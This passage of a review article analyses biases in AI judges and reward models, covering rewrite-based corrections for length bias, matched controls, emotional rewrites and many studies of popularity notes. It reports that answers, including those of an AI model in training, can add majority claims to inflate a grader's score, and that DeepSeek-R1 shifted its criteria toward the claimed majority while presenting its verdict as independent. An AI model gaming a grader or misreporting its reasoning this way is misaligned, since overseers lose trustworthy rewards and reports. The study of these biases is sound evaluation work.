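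In a third experiment, Reber and colleagues used 5,148 answers with human ratings to measure how much helpfulness affects the scores from the reward model ArmoRM. They gradually made helpful answers more likely to be complex as well. The true effect of helpfulness was unknown, but it should have stayed constant. The naive estimate rose as the correlation between helpfulness and complexity increased. The double-rewrite estimate stayed much closer to constant and was steadier than the single-rewrite one.

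### Length bias in real reward models

On real reward models and ordinary collections of answers, the naive method gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for positive sentiment. The length result is the most surprising, since a preference for long answers is one of the best-known biases of reward models. Reber and colleagues suggest that this preference may mainly be an artifact of naive comparisons. Long answers in these collections may score well because they are better in other ways.

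One of the printed examples shows how the sign of length's measured effect can change. A short answer about why people shake their limbs after stretching scored 0.113, and GPT-4o's longer version scored 0.127. When GPT-4o shortened the answer again, the score rose to 0.138. Length seems to raise the score when the longer version is compared with the original, but to lower it when both versions are GPT-4o rewrites.

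They also print ArmoRM's scores for eight randomly chosen answers from a collection of simple explanations. With one rewrite, the longer version scores higher all eight times, by 0.019 on average. With two, it scores higher five times, by 0.002 on average. Eight answers are too few to prove much, but they illustrate the correction's effect.

The choice of method can also affect which reward model looks better. NCSOFT built a reward model to reduce several biases of an earlier one, including length bias. RATE's estimates show a smaller improvement on length than the naive comparison does, and they suggest the new model may have started to penalize complexity.

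The method is cheap, at about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice. It also works for judges that compare two answers. These judges can be shown the first and second rewrites as a pair.

### What a second rewrite can't fix

Spelling corrections cancel because they happen in both directions, but the difference in length in the winter example does not. The version with the aside is always longer than the version without it, and the aside always interrupts the flow. RATE would therefore measure the combined effect of the aside's content, its length and the interruption, and could not show which of them affected the judge.

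The method also fails when the first rewrite removes information that the second can't restore. One answer in Reber and colleagues' data summarized a conversation about treating anxiety, and scored 0.164. When asked to make it less helpful, GPT-4o reduced it to "There are pills and talking," which scored 0.047. When asked to make that version more helpful, GPT-4o requested more details, because the text no longer showed what the conversation was about. This request scored 0.040. Comparing the two rewrites therefore suggests that helpfulness slightly lowers the reward model's score, although the helpful original scored much higher than either rewrite.

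Some rewrite instructions don't suit the text. A neutral question about folding clothes has no obvious sentiment, and rewriting it twice for sentiment produced a question about clothes that were "annoyingly the same size". GPT-4o also sometimes answered a question it was supposed to rewrite. Reber and colleagues caught such cases by reading samples and adjusting their instructions. They concede that the quality of a rewrite is ultimately subjective.

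The second assumption can fail too. If a reward model penalizes asides only in clumsily written answers, a method that compares only polished answers will miss the effect.

Smaller edits would reduce these problems. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), a language model first finds the phrases that carry the property. The rewriting model is then instructed to edit only those phrases, unless the answer would stop making sense without other changes, and to keep everything else as close to the original as possible, including length, style and errors.

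### Matched controls

When a side effect is inseparable from the property, researchers can create it on its own and measure how much it matters. For the effect of an off-topic aside, they could add one of three sentences to the wrong answer about winter, each nine words long:

| Added sentence | Purpose |
|---|---|
| The rings of Saturn consist mostly of water ice. | The off-topic aside |
| The greater the distance, the less heat we get. | Padding of equal length with no new information |
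| The Sun also stays up for fewer hours then. | Relevant new information of equal length |

If the padding changes as many verdicts as the sentence about Saturn, and in the same direction, length or repetition may be enough to explain the result. If only the Saturn sentence has an effect, its topic is the likely cause. The third sentence is true and part of the real explanation, so a good judge might reward it. If a judge penalizes it as much as the other two, it probably penalizes any added sentence.

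*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy et al., 2026) shows how much a control can change a conclusion. When the researchers changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they merely paraphrased one sentence in each question, it changed 14.1% of its answers, and the difference was not statistically significant. Without the paraphrase control, the first result would look like gender bias.

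The main control is a paraphrase that changes about the same share of the text as the edit being tested, to within half a percentage point where possible. With this control, only 5 of 120 tests were significant in a recheck of an earlier medical study that had reported effects of gender and writing style. However, a clear gender bias remained in a task where models guess people's occupations from short biographies.

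Yang and colleagues also tried a simpler control, a fixed off-topic sentence at the start of the prompt. That works for a study of gender, but off-topic text is the cue being tested in a study of distraction bias, so the control there has to be relevant text.

### The unexplained effect of emotional rewrites

The emotional rewrites in CALM lack such a control. GPT-4-Turbo rewrote answers to mathematics and science questions in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. It was told to keep the content, length and conclusion the same. One angry answer about the price of two cars gives the correct total of $160 but begins "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?"

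The better answer in these pairs is better only in clarity and coherence, so if an angry rewrite makes it less clear than the other answer, the judge is right to change its verdict. The excess still includes these justified changes, because the repeated prompt contains the original answer, not a neutral rewrite.

Lukassen and colleagues found that some of these rewrites changed almost every judge's verdict, while others changed almost none. In their statistical model, after allowing for differences between judges, differences between prompts accounted for 90% of the variation in whether the 2026 LLM judges changed their verdicts, compared with 42% for all tests together. They suggest that the questions may be hard for any AI judge, or that the rewrites may have changed more than the tone.

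A third explanation is which answer had the emotional tone. The share of verdicts that changed for the median LLM judge of 2026 depended enormously on this:

| Tone | Added to the better answer | Added to the worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 44% | 2% |
| Sad | 75% | 1% |
| Angry | 80% | 1% |
| Fearful | 76% | 2% |

This is because, as with the typed decision models, there were hardly any wrong verdicts to correct. The statistical model had no separate term for which answer was rewritten, so it treated the effect of that choice as a difference between prompts. That effect probably makes up a large part of the 90%.

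The overlap between judges supports this. When one 2026 LLM judge changed its verdict on an emotional rewrite, another also changed its verdict in 81% of cases, compared with only 10% when the first kept its verdict. A rough calculation from the table gives 70% and 16% for judges that share only their reactions to the tone and to which answer has it. Those reactions are therefore enough to explain most of the overlap. The rest may come from hard questions or bad rewrites.

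Hard questions seem the less likely of the two, because the median LLM judge of 2026 picked the better answer in 97% of the original pairs. Still, a judge can be right about a pair and only just prefer the better answer, so that a small disturbance is enough to change its mind. Several checks could help to separate the explanations:

- **Human ratings of the same pairs.** People would compare the original pair and the rewritten pair, and rate clarity and correctness separately from tone. If they found the angry answer less clear than its rival, the rewrite changed too much. If they found it just as clear as before but the judges still rejected it, the judges are probably biased. If they could hardly choose between the original answers, the pair was a close call from the start. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues did something similar in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), collecting human preferences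 on pairs made with RATE's double rewrite.
- **Padding matched for length.** Neutral filler could replace the angry phrases, in the same places and with the same number of words. If this changes the verdict too, the interruptions may matter more than the anger.
- **Relevant text of equal length.** Useful details could go in the same places instead. A judge that still changes its verdict may be reacting to almost any alteration of the answer.
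- **A calm version of the angry answer.** This is RATE's second rewrite. If the judge still rejects the answer once it is calm again, the first rewrite probably did lasting damage to its quality.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, did have human raters check their tone rewrites, and the raters found the quality of the answers unchanged. The rewrites had only a slight effect on the judge they studied most closely, Meta's small model Llama-3.1-8B. Its average score on a scale from 1 to 10 moved by no more than 0.34 points on any of nine benchmarks. How much of the effect in CALM comes from emotion remains unknown, because the favorable rewrites in this study only added a few neutral, scholarly terms, which is far milder than CALM's anger or fear, and the judges scored one answer at a time instead of comparing two.

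## Notes saying that most people prefer an answer

Popularity claims are easiest to test as notes, because the wording of both answers stays the same. Most of the experiments use a single sentence with a made-up percentage.

### ChatGPT, Vicuna and human raters in 2023

CoBBLEr's note said that 85% of people preferred one of the answers, and each judge saw every pair twice. ChatGPT followed the note both times in 86% of pairs, Vicuna in 81% and GPT-4 in none. A judge choosing at random would do so in 25%. The rate was above 70% for ten of the 16 judges and reached 95% for MPT, a small open model. It was 85% for InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model in the same size class as GPT-4, so size alone did not prevent the bias.

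People followed the note too. Paid workers in the study by Koo and colleagues did so in 47% of pairs, while random clicking would produce only 25%, though some workers may have used the note as a shortcut. The study compares the 47% with Vicuna's 81%, but the average gap between people and models was smaller. The average over all 16 AI judges was 57%, or 68% without the four that rarely gave a valid verdict. So the typical AI judge of 2023 was more easily swayed than a person, but human verdicts are not a safe reference either if the raters can see how others supposedly voted.

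The human score must be converted before it can be compared with an excess. When a rater has a settled opinion on a pair but follows both notes, one of the two verdicts changes. If raters had a settled opinion on every pair where they followed both notes, the human score of 47% of pairs corresponds to about 24 changed verdicts per 100, including any that changed by chance.

For eight of the judges, Koo and colleagues also varied the percentage. In one version they drew it at random between 50% and 85%, and in another the note said that 0% of people preferred the named answer. These are the percentages of pairs in which the judge followed the note:

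| Judge | Note claims 85% | Note claims 50 to 85% | Note claims 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| ChatGPT | 86 | 70 | 0 |
| InstructGPT | 85 | 84 | 56 |
| Cohere | 82 | 65 | 0 |
| Alpaca | 75 | 68 | 52 |
| Vicuna | 81 | 96 | 79 |
| Baize | 82 | 75 | 32 |
| WizardLM | 76 | 76 | 27 |

If 0% of people prefer System Star, presumably they all prefer System Square. A judge that understands the note and follows the majority should therefore avoid the named answer, as ChatGPT and the Cohere model did. Vicuna, InstructGPT and Alpaca still chose the named answer in more than half of the pairs. Koo and colleagues suggest that these models react to the words "people believe that System Star is better" and largely ignore the number. If so, "bandwagon bias" may be the wrong name, because a note that simply said "System Star is better" might have swayed them just as much.

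### Six judges of 2024

CALM does not report an excess for its popularity notes, but it does report the two rates needed to calculate one:

| Judge | Consistency rate | Robustness rate | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-3.5 | 0.915 | 0.610 | 0.305 |
| ChatGPT | 0.906 | 0.688 | 0.218 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.856 | 0.638 | 0.218 |
| GLM-4 | 0.884 | 0.690 | 0.194 |
| Qwen2 | 0.904 | 0.710 | 0.194 |
| GPT-4o | 0.925 | 0.791 | 0.134 |

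Claude-3.5 was generally the most robust judge in CALM, but popularity notes affected it more than any other judge. Once chance is subtracted, the notes affected GPT-4-Turbo and ChatGPT equally, although GPT-4-Turbo has a lower robustness rate.

These figures are probably too high, because the two rates may come from different pairs. Ye and colleagues used only 150 pairs for the popularity test, while the consistency rate seems to cover all 439 pairs of the alignment set. Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026) reused CALM's data in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* and list only two of its five sources for these 150 pairs. One of the two, Emerton-DPO, pairs GPT-4 answers with GPT-4-Turbo answers, which are often hard to tell apart. In the study by Lukassen and colleagues, cues changed the verdicts of typed decision models most often on this source. Judges are probably also less consistent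 on such pairs. If so, the consistency rate for the 150 pairs is lower than the one in the table, and the excess is smaller too.

The small sample also adds uncertainty, because with 150 pairs a robustness rate can easily be off by 6 to 8 points. When Lukassen and colleagues retested GPT-4o on all 439 pairs, with shuffled answers and a temperature of 0, they found an excess of only 3 in 100, against about 13 in CALM. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, which CALM calls ChatGPT, the excess was 15 rather than 22. Nobody seems to have retested Claude-3.5 this way, so its 31 is best treated as a rough upper estimate.

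In a separate test, Ye and colleagues asked GPT-4-Turbo and Claude-3.5 to find possible sources of bias in judging prompts. GPT-4-Turbo identified the popularity claim every time, and Claude-3.5 did so in 92% of cases. Both models could evidently spot such a note when asked to look for one, but they still changed their verdicts because of it when comparing answers.

### Reasoning models in 2025

Reasoning models write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer, which might help them notice that an unsupported percentage is weak evidence of an answer's quality. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* with two reasoning models and three ordinary language models. DeepSeek-R1 is paired with DeepSeek-V3, from the same family, and the smaller R1-70b is paired with Llama 3.3, the model it is based on. The fifth judge, GPT-4o,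 has no reasoning counterpart in the study.

Wang and colleagues tested the judges on eight datasets. Four contained answer pairs from public preference data, much of it from the same sources as CALM's alignment set. The other four contained ten-option multiple-choice questions on mathematics, chemistry, history and psychology. They added a false statement to both kinds of data, claiming that most people favored an incorrect answer. They ran every experiment three times at a temperature of 0.7 and averaged the results.

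On the preference data, the note did a lot of damage. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after it:

| Judge | Reasoning model | Emerton-DPO | Orca-DPO | Py-DPO | Truthy-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 73 → 37 | 71 → 54 | 74 → 58 | 63 → 50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 70 → 25 | 78 → 42 | 75 → 45 | 62 → 43 |
| R1-70b | Yes | 73 → 29 | 70 → 35 | 65 → 53 | 62 → 42 |
| Llama 3.3 | No | 75 → 19 | 67 → 35 | 85 → 55 | 68 → 40 |
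| GPT-4o | No | 76 → 65 | 72 → 65 | 79 → 72 | 65 → 61 |

Wang and colleagues did not measure how often the judges change their verdicts when the same prompt is repeated, so we can't calculate how many more verdicts changed because of the note. But chance can't explain the largest drops in accuracy. A judge that chose at random would be right half the time, whereas DeepSeek-R1 was right in only 37% of the Emerton pairs after the note was added, so it must have moved systematically toward the answer presented as popular.

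The paper concludes from these results that reasoning models "tend to be more vulnerable to bandwagon bias", but its own table suggests otherwise. DeepSeek-R1 lost less accuracy than DeepSeek-V3 on all four sets, and R1-70b lost less than Llama 3.3 on three of the four. One of those three, Py-DPO, is weak evidence because Llama 3.3 started 20 points higher and both models ended at about the same accuracy. Still, the reasoning model also had the higher robustness rate in seven of the eight matched comparisons.

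GPT-4o is the only ordinary model that did clearly better than the reasoning models, and it may differ from them in many ways besides reasoning. Even with GPT-4o included, the ordinary models lost 25 points on average and the reasoning models lost 24. The table does support the paper's more modest point that reasoning is not enough to protect a judge, though it may help a little.

Effects on the factual sets were small and mixed, with changes in accuracy ranging from −10 to +8 points. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 92% to 82% in mathematics but rose from 76% to 81% in chemistry. Only one of the two matched pairs supports Wang and colleagues' claim that reasoning models are more robust on this material. In both mathematics and chemistry, DeepSeek-R1 kept more of its answers than DeepSeek-V3, but R1-70b kept fewer than Llama 3.3. The history and psychology results show the same pattern but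 are less trustworthy, because each reasoning model has the same three figures for both subjects, which may be a copying error.

On factual questions, a changed answer often had little to do with the claimed majority. GPT-4o kept 37% of its chemistry answers after the note, but its accuracy fell by only 10 points. With ten options, a model that doesn't know the answer can easily switch from one wrong option to another, and at a temperature of 0.7 it would often do so without any note. A consistency rate would have measured how often answers change on their own.

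It is also unclear why the note did less damage here. A model may be better at resisting a false claim about what most people prefer when it can work out the correct answer. But the difference could also come from the task, since the model picks one of ten short options instead of comparing two full answers.

Wang and colleagues also read the reasoning that the two DeepSeek-R1 models wrote before their verdicts. The models typically began by evaluating the answers independently, then noted that the claimed majority conflicted with their evaluation. They gradually shifted their criteria until these favored the popular answer, but still presented the verdict as independent.

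If that description is accurate, a longer explanation can give a judge more room to justify the majority's choice. But written reasoning doesn't always show what determined a verdict, and the comparison with DeepSeek-V3 gives no sign that the extra steps made matters worse overall.

### Judges of late 2026

The most complete results on current judges come from Lukassen and colleagues, whose popularity notes always named the worse answer. The table gives the excess in changed verdicts per 100, next to the excess for the control note about a software engineer:

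| Judge | Popularity note (95% interval) | Neutral note | Conclusion on popularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Typed decision models** | | | |
| Clef | 27 (23 to 31) | 2 | Bias |
| Perplexity Decider | 26 (22 to 30) | 2 | Bias |
| Jev | 20 (16 to 24) | 3 | Bias |
| Kev | 19 (16 to 22) | 5 | Bias |
| Clef Flash | 12 (9 to 15) | 5 | Bias |
| D1 | 7 (5 to 9) | 5 | Unclear |
| Tev1 | 4 (3 to 6) | 5 | Unclear |
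| Solar Decide | 3 (0 to 6) | 3 | Unclear |
| **LLM judges** | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 6 (4 to 9) | 2 | Unclear |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6 (3 to 9) | −1 | Unclear |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5 (4 to 7) | 2 | Unclear |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3 (1 to 6) | 2 | Unclear |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1 (0 to 2) | 1 | No bias |

Five of the eight typed decision models are biased by the criterion that the whole interval for the excess must lie above 5 in 100. None of the five LLM judges meets that criterion, but only GPT-6.1 Sol is clearly below the margin. The other four all showed a statistically significant effect, and the true excess for each could be above or below 5 in 100, so "not shown to be biased" describes them more fairly than "unbiased".

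The most strongly affected models became much worse at picking the better answer. Clef preferred it in 75% of the original pairs, but in only about 48% after the note was added. Jev dropped from 78% to about 56%. The losses were smaller for LLM judges, at 8 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 1 point for GPT-6.1 Sol.

LLM judges have not clearly become more resistant to popularity notes since 2024. The 2026 models do much better than GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had an excess of 15, but GPT-4o already had an excess of only 3 in the same test.

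Claude Sonnet 5.5 can explain why such a note is irrelevant. Lukassen and colleagues print one of its explanations, about two answers to a question asking how far the assistant is from Paris. The better answer says that an AI has no physical location, and the worse one says only that it isn't sure. The note claimed that 90% of people preferred the worse answer. Claude rejected the claim, writing that "Popularity is not a measure of accuracy", and kept its verdict. Across all pairs, though, the notes changed about 6 of its verdicts per 100 beyond chance. One sensible explanation is therefore weak evidence that a judge ignores popularity in general.

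The neutral note helps reveal weaker effects, such as the popularity claim's small influence on Tev1. On average, the popularity note raised the probability that Tev1 gave to the answer the note named by 4 percentage points, while the neutral note lowered it by 4. Counting changed verdicts misses this difference, because the two notes changed about the same number and the count ignores the direction of the changes.

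Popularity notes mostly changed different judges' verdicts on different pairs. When one typed decision model changed its verdict after a popularity note, another also did so in 26% of cases, compared with 14% when the first kept its verdict. For emotional rewrites, the figures were 74% and 11%. Popularity notes therefore don't seem to change every judge's verdict on the same small set of pairs.

### One claim, six criteria and three formats

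A judge might reasonably think that a popular answer is more helpful to people without thinking that it contains more detail. Lukassen and colleagues could check whether typed decision models make this distinction, because one of their request formats asks a separate question about each of six criteria.

Splitting a judgment into separate criteria did not prevent the note from swaying the models, and its effect was about the same on each criterion. Averaged over all eight models, the note raised the probability that the named answer was judged more helpful by 10 percentage points, more accurate by 9, and more detailed by 9. The level of detail is visible in the answers themselves, so a made-up percentage should not change that judgment at all. The note seems to create a general preference for the named answer, which then affects every criterion.

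The format of the request matters a great deal for some models, even when the text is nearly the same. Lukassen and colleagues compared three:

| Format | What the model receives | Clef's robustness rate | Tev1's robustness rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CALM | Question, answers and note as one block of text | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| Native | A separate labeled field for each of them | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Decomposed | Separate fields, and one question per criterion | 0.96 | 0.88 |

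Clef was the most easily swayed model in the CALM format and the most robust in the other two. Perhaps the note affects Clef less when a label separates the note from the answers. That can't be the whole explanation, since the same change made Tev1 less robust. The format made hardly any difference to Jev, Kev and D1. Overall, five models were biased in the CALM format, seven in the native format and six in the decomposed format.

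Lukassen and colleagues recommend that developers use Tev1 or D1 if the input may contain popularity claims. D1's robustness rate stays between 0.90 and 0.93 in all three formats, but Tev1's advantage shrinks or disappears outside the CALM format. Anyone choosing a judge for its robustness to popularity claims should test it in the format they will use.

### Qwen3.8-27B and the decision models built on it

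Two of the typed decision models, Perplexity Decider and Clef, were built from Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model that Lukassen and colleagues also tested as an LLM judge. This allows an unusually direct comparison. Qwen had an excess of 6 in 100, while the two models built from it had 26 and 27. Both differences are highly significant.

Part of the gap comes from noise, since Qwen changes about 9% of its verdicts when given the same prompt again and the two decision models almost never do. But much of the gap is real. Before subtracting these repeat-prompt changes, popularity notes still change 15% of Qwen's verdicts and 26 to 27% of the decision models'. In the answer-order test, by contrast, the difference comes mostly from Qwen's noise. Clef's excess was 14 and Qwen's was 6, but the two had changed nearly the same share of verdicts before the subtraction.

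Lukassen and colleagues list several possible causes, which their experiment cannot separate:

- The additional training may have made the model more responsive to any statement about which option is better.
- The typed request presents the material differently from an ordinary prompt.
- Qwen writes a short explanation before its verdict, and the decision models don't.
- The verdict comes from a probability instead of generated text.

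Clef's results in the other two formats narrow down the cause a little. If Clef repeats its verdicts as reliably there as in the CALM format, its excess was about 7 in the native format and 4 in the decomposed one, close to Qwen's 6. The additional training therefore did not make Clef unable to ignore popularity notes in general. All three formats use a typed request without an explanation, so that can't be enough to cause the bias either. Clef's bias seems to come from the combination of its training and one particular layout.

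Perplexity Decider, by contrast, was easy to sway in all three formats, with a robustness rate of 0.74 in the CALM format and about 0.80 in the other two. The way Perplexity turned Qwen into a decision model may have created a more general weakness, or the missing explanation may matter more for this model than for Clef. Asking Qwen for a verdict without an explanation would be an easy way to test the second possibility.

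### Diffusion models as judges

Nearly all LLM judges read a prompt from left to right and write their reply piece by piece. They can't take the second answer into account while processing the first. Diffusion language models work on a whole block of text at once, gradually turning noise into words, and can in principle read a prompt in both directions. Casu and colleagues suspected that this might make diffusion models less prone to some biases, and published the first test in November 2026.

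Three of the six judges were diffusion models, and each was matched with a conventional model of similar ability: Mercury-2 with Claude-Haiku-4.5, LLaDA-2.1-flash with Nemotron-3-Super, and DiffusionGemma with Gemma-4-26B-A4B, which shares its underlying design. All six were run at a temperature of 0.7 on nine of CALM's bias tests, including 150 pairs with popularity notes.

Diffusion models changed fewer verdicts after a popularity note because they change fewer verdicts anyway. Their average robustness rate with these notes was 7.0 percentage points higher, one of the largest leads in the nine tests, but their average consistency rate on the same pairs was also 6.9 points higher. The excess was therefore practically the same for both groups.

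Both figures are quite uncertain. The 95% interval for the lead in robustness runs from 3.8 to 10.3 points, and the one for consistency runs from 1.8 to 11.8. There could be a real difference in bandwagon bias of a few points in either direction, but the study provides no evidence for one.

A single model's consistency may account for much of the diffusion models' apparent lead. Averaged over all nine biases, the diffusion models were 4.7 points more robust, but the difference fell to 0.8 points when Claude-Haiku-4.5 was excluded and was no longer statistically significant. Casu and colleagues do not give this breakdown for popularity notes alone.

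In the researchers' illustration of bandwagon bias, the task is to write a positive tweet, and the note claims that 90% of people prefer the second answer. Five judges keep their verdicts and Claude-Haiku-4.5 changes its own. This single case could mislead readers, because Claude-Haiku-4.5 might well have changed its verdict without the note. When the researchers repeated prompts from the answer-order test without any change, it reversed 116 of 438 verdicts, or about one in four.

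### Whether the percentage matters

Ye and colleagues concluded in 2024 that the claimed percentage has no significant effect on how many verdicts change. In 2026, Lukassen and colleagues found that a majority of 90% swayed every typed decision model more than a majority of 60% did. Their robustness rates were:

| Judge | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median typed decision model | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
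| Median LLM judge of 2026 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they tested mostly different judges. Both tested GPT-4o. Ye and colleagues report that its robustness hardly depended on the percentage, and Lukassen and colleagues confirm this, with robustness rates of 0.93 at 60% and 0.92 at 90%. The studies disagree most clearly on GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose robustness rate fell from 0.86 to 0.75 in the newer study.

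Sample size is a likely reason. With CALM's 150 pairs, a 7-point difference between two percentages, like the median typed decision model's, would be hard to distinguish from chance. Lukassen and colleagues had 439 pairs, and most of their typed decision models give almost the same verdict every time, which makes small differences much easier to see.

Older results from Koo and colleagues also suggest that the effect of the claimed majority's size depends on the judge. When the note claimed a majority of 85%, ChatGPT followed it in 86% of pairs, compared with 70% when the claimed percentage was usually lower. InstructGPT and WizardLM showed almost no difference, and Vicuna followed the note more often when the percentage was usually lower.

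On balance, the newer study is more convincing, and the percentage probably does matter for many judges, but less than the presence of a claimed majority. For the median typed decision model, the neutral note changed about 5 in 100 verdicts, a note claiming 60% changed about 13, and one claiming 90% changed about 20. So roughly half of the increase over the neutral note came from claiming a modest majority, and raising the invented figure to 90% added the rest.

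## Answers that claim popular support for themselves

The researchers added the popularity notes to the judge's prompt, which most people can't do. But anyone who writes an answer can end it with "Most people agree that this is the reason". The writer could be a student whose homework an AI judge grades, a seller describing a product to AI shopping assistants, or an AI model in training whose reward depends on the judge's score. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) criticize the earlier tests because changing the judge's instructions requires unrealistic access.

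Also, the writer of an answer benefits if the judge believes its popularity claim, whereas a note might come from a more neutral source, such as someone who ran a survey. A judge might therefore ignore the claim or even hold it against the answer, so the results for notes may not apply to answers.

### Praise for the answer and statements about the topic

"Most people prefer this answer" is a statement about the answer, so deleting it removes no information about the topic. "It is widely believed that the Earth is farther from the Sun in winter" is a statement about the topic, and it may well be true even though the belief is false. A good answer could include it to correct the misconception, so deleting it could make the answer worse. A judge assessing accuracy should treat it like any other factual statement.

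The distinction is not always clear. "Most people agree that this is the reason" describes what people believe, but its only role in the example is to support the answer. *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark of passages in news articles that trigger cognitive biases, counts a reference to the majority as a trigger only if the wording creates social pressure or implies that disagreeing would be unreasonable. Citing a poll is not enough by itself, but a sentence saying that millions of parents have already switched to a new baby formula counts.

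The largest collection of facts reworded as common beliefs is FrameRef, which De Lima, Liu and Yang (2026) introduced in *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models*. They took 191,817 true and false claims and had a small language model rewrite each in five ways. For example, the claim that the guitarist Stevie Ray Vaughan was born in Dallas became "It is widely acknowledged that Stevie Ray Vaughan was born in Dallas, Texas." A second model checked whether the main assertion had stayed the same, and about 8% of rewrites failed. The versions that claimed a consensus failed most often, possibly because such a sentence is literally true whenever enough people accept the claim, whether or not they are right.

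De Lima and colleagues also collected 2,400 human judgments, half of them on false claims. The consensus wording did not clearly make false claims more believable. Among people who knew little about the topic, 44% of judgments accepted false claims in the consensus wording and 52% accepted false claims in plain wording, and neither figure differed significantly from 50%. The experiments with AI models can't show how a standard AI judge reacts, because the researchers trained the models to be more lenient toward false claims in one of the wordings. A simple way to find out would be to run standard judges on these claims.

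### Wrong solutions with a claimed majority

Hwang and colleagues ran the most direct test of popularity claims inside answers. They took up to 100 mathematics questions from each of five benchmarks and all 40 from a sixth, AMC. GPT-4o wrote a wrong solution to every question, with errors in calculation, logic or notation. The researchers checked that each solution reasoned coherently, then had 14 LLM judges score it from 0 to 5, with and without an added sentence claiming popular support.

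The popularity claims came in five wordings. According to two of them, 93% of people agree with the solution or support its approach, and according to the other three, 93% would rate it highly. All five are about the solution itself, so they add nothing to the mathematics.

The paper discusses four judges in detail: GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and two sizes of Alibaba's open model Qwen 2.5. This table adds five of the other ten:

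| Judge | Benchmarks on which the average score rose | Range of changes in the score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 7B | 6 of 6 | +2.8% to +6.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5 of 6 | −0.2% to +4.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 5 of 6 | −0.2% to +2.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4 of 6 | −1.8% to +2.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 2 of 6 | −1.6% to +1.0% |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B | 0 of 6 | −3.4% to −0.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 of 6 | −4.0% to 0.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 of 6 | −5.0% to −0.1% |
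| GPT-4o | 0 of 6 | −6.5% to −2.6% |

For the four main judges, the claim raised the average score in 11 of 24 cases, by an average of 1.4%, or about 0.05 points on the five-point scale. The score fell in the other 13 cases. Over all 24 cases, the claim lowered scores by about 0.7%, mostly because of GPT-4o.

Across all 14 judges, scores rose in about 30 of 84 cases. If the claim had no effect and scores varied only by chance, they would rise in about half of them. So the judges don't generally reward the claim, although some clearly do, such as Qwen 2 7B, which gave higher scores on every benchmark.

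Hwang and colleagues conclude that all 14 judges are vulnerable to persuasion and that larger models are not much safer. That conclusion covers seven techniques, and claiming majority support was one of the weakest. By comparison, referring to the judge's own past verdicts raised scores in 22 of 24 cases. The three open models with 70 billion parameters or more resisted the majority claim fairly well, raising the scores they gave in only 3 of 18 cases.

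Very small judges can react erratically. LLaMA 3.2 1B raised its average score on the 40 AMC questions from 3.07 to 4.40 but lowered its average on the other five benchmarks. A combined average over all six would make this judge look moderately receptive to the claim, although it wasn't on any of them.

### Why GPT-4o gave lower scores

GPT-4o's lower scores for wrong solutions that claim popular support could reflect better grading or a penalty for the claim itself. The test doesn't show which, because every solution in it was wrong. The same problem arises when invented citations are added only to the worse answer. Adding the same sentences to correct solutions would show whether GPT-4o penalizes those too.

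The study also lacks a neutral sentence as a control, so part of the drop could come from adding any non-mathematical remark. The sentences about experts, such as "A math expert reviewed this solution for accuracy", can partly replace this control. On all six benchmarks, GPT-4o lowered its scores more after the majority claim than after these sentences. The difference was largest on AMC, where scores fell 6.4% after the majority claim and 1.1% after the sentences about experts. The content of the majority claim therefore probably contributed to the drop.

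The effect of popularity claims is small compared with the judges' ordinary errors. Without a claim, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the wrong solutions average scores of 3.9 to 4.4 out of 5. The prompt also asked about clarity and completeness, so a wrong solution could deserve some points, but hardly that many. GPT-4o was stricter, with averages between 2.6 and 3.3, and the claim lowered them by at most 0.19 points.

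### One comparison test and one with very good answers

Hwang and colleagues also had Qwen 2.5 14B compare two solutions to each of 100 questions, in both orders. When they added the majority claim to solution A, its win rate rose from 36% to 41%. Solution B's win rate also rose, from 41% to 42%, because fewer comparisons ended in ties.

With 100 questions, a gain of five percentage points is weak evidence. The margin of error for a win rate of 36% is about 9 points in either direction. Using the same questions before and after makes the comparison more precise, but we can't calculate how much more because the paper gives only the totals, not how many verdicts changed in each direction. The researchers also chose a judge that had raised its scores on five of the six benchmarks, and with GPT-4o as the judge, the win rate might well have fallen.

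Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, tested AI judges on answers that mention that "most people think X". They wanted to know whether the judges could safely check the work of customer service chatbots and network management systems. The judges included GPT-4o and JudgeLM, a small open model fine-tuned for judging.

Gao and colleagues started with 142 questions and kept the 50 whose answers GPT-4o had rated highest, typically 9 or 10 out of 10. GPT-4o then rewrote each answer in eleven ways, one of which added a popularity claim, and revised any rewrite that did not score above 9 to improve it. The judges generally gave the altered answers lower average scores than the originals, and Gao and colleagues conclude that modern judges are robust to such cues.

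This is weak evidence about popularity claims. The original answers averaged 9.12 with GPT-4o, so adding a claim could raise the average by less than a point. The originals were also hard to beat because they were chosen for their high ratings, some of which were probably due to luck. GPT-4o rewrote the whole answer, so the claim may not have been the only change. Hwang and colleagues avoided this problem by adding a sentence to an otherwise identical solution.

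### Best-seller labels and GitHub stars

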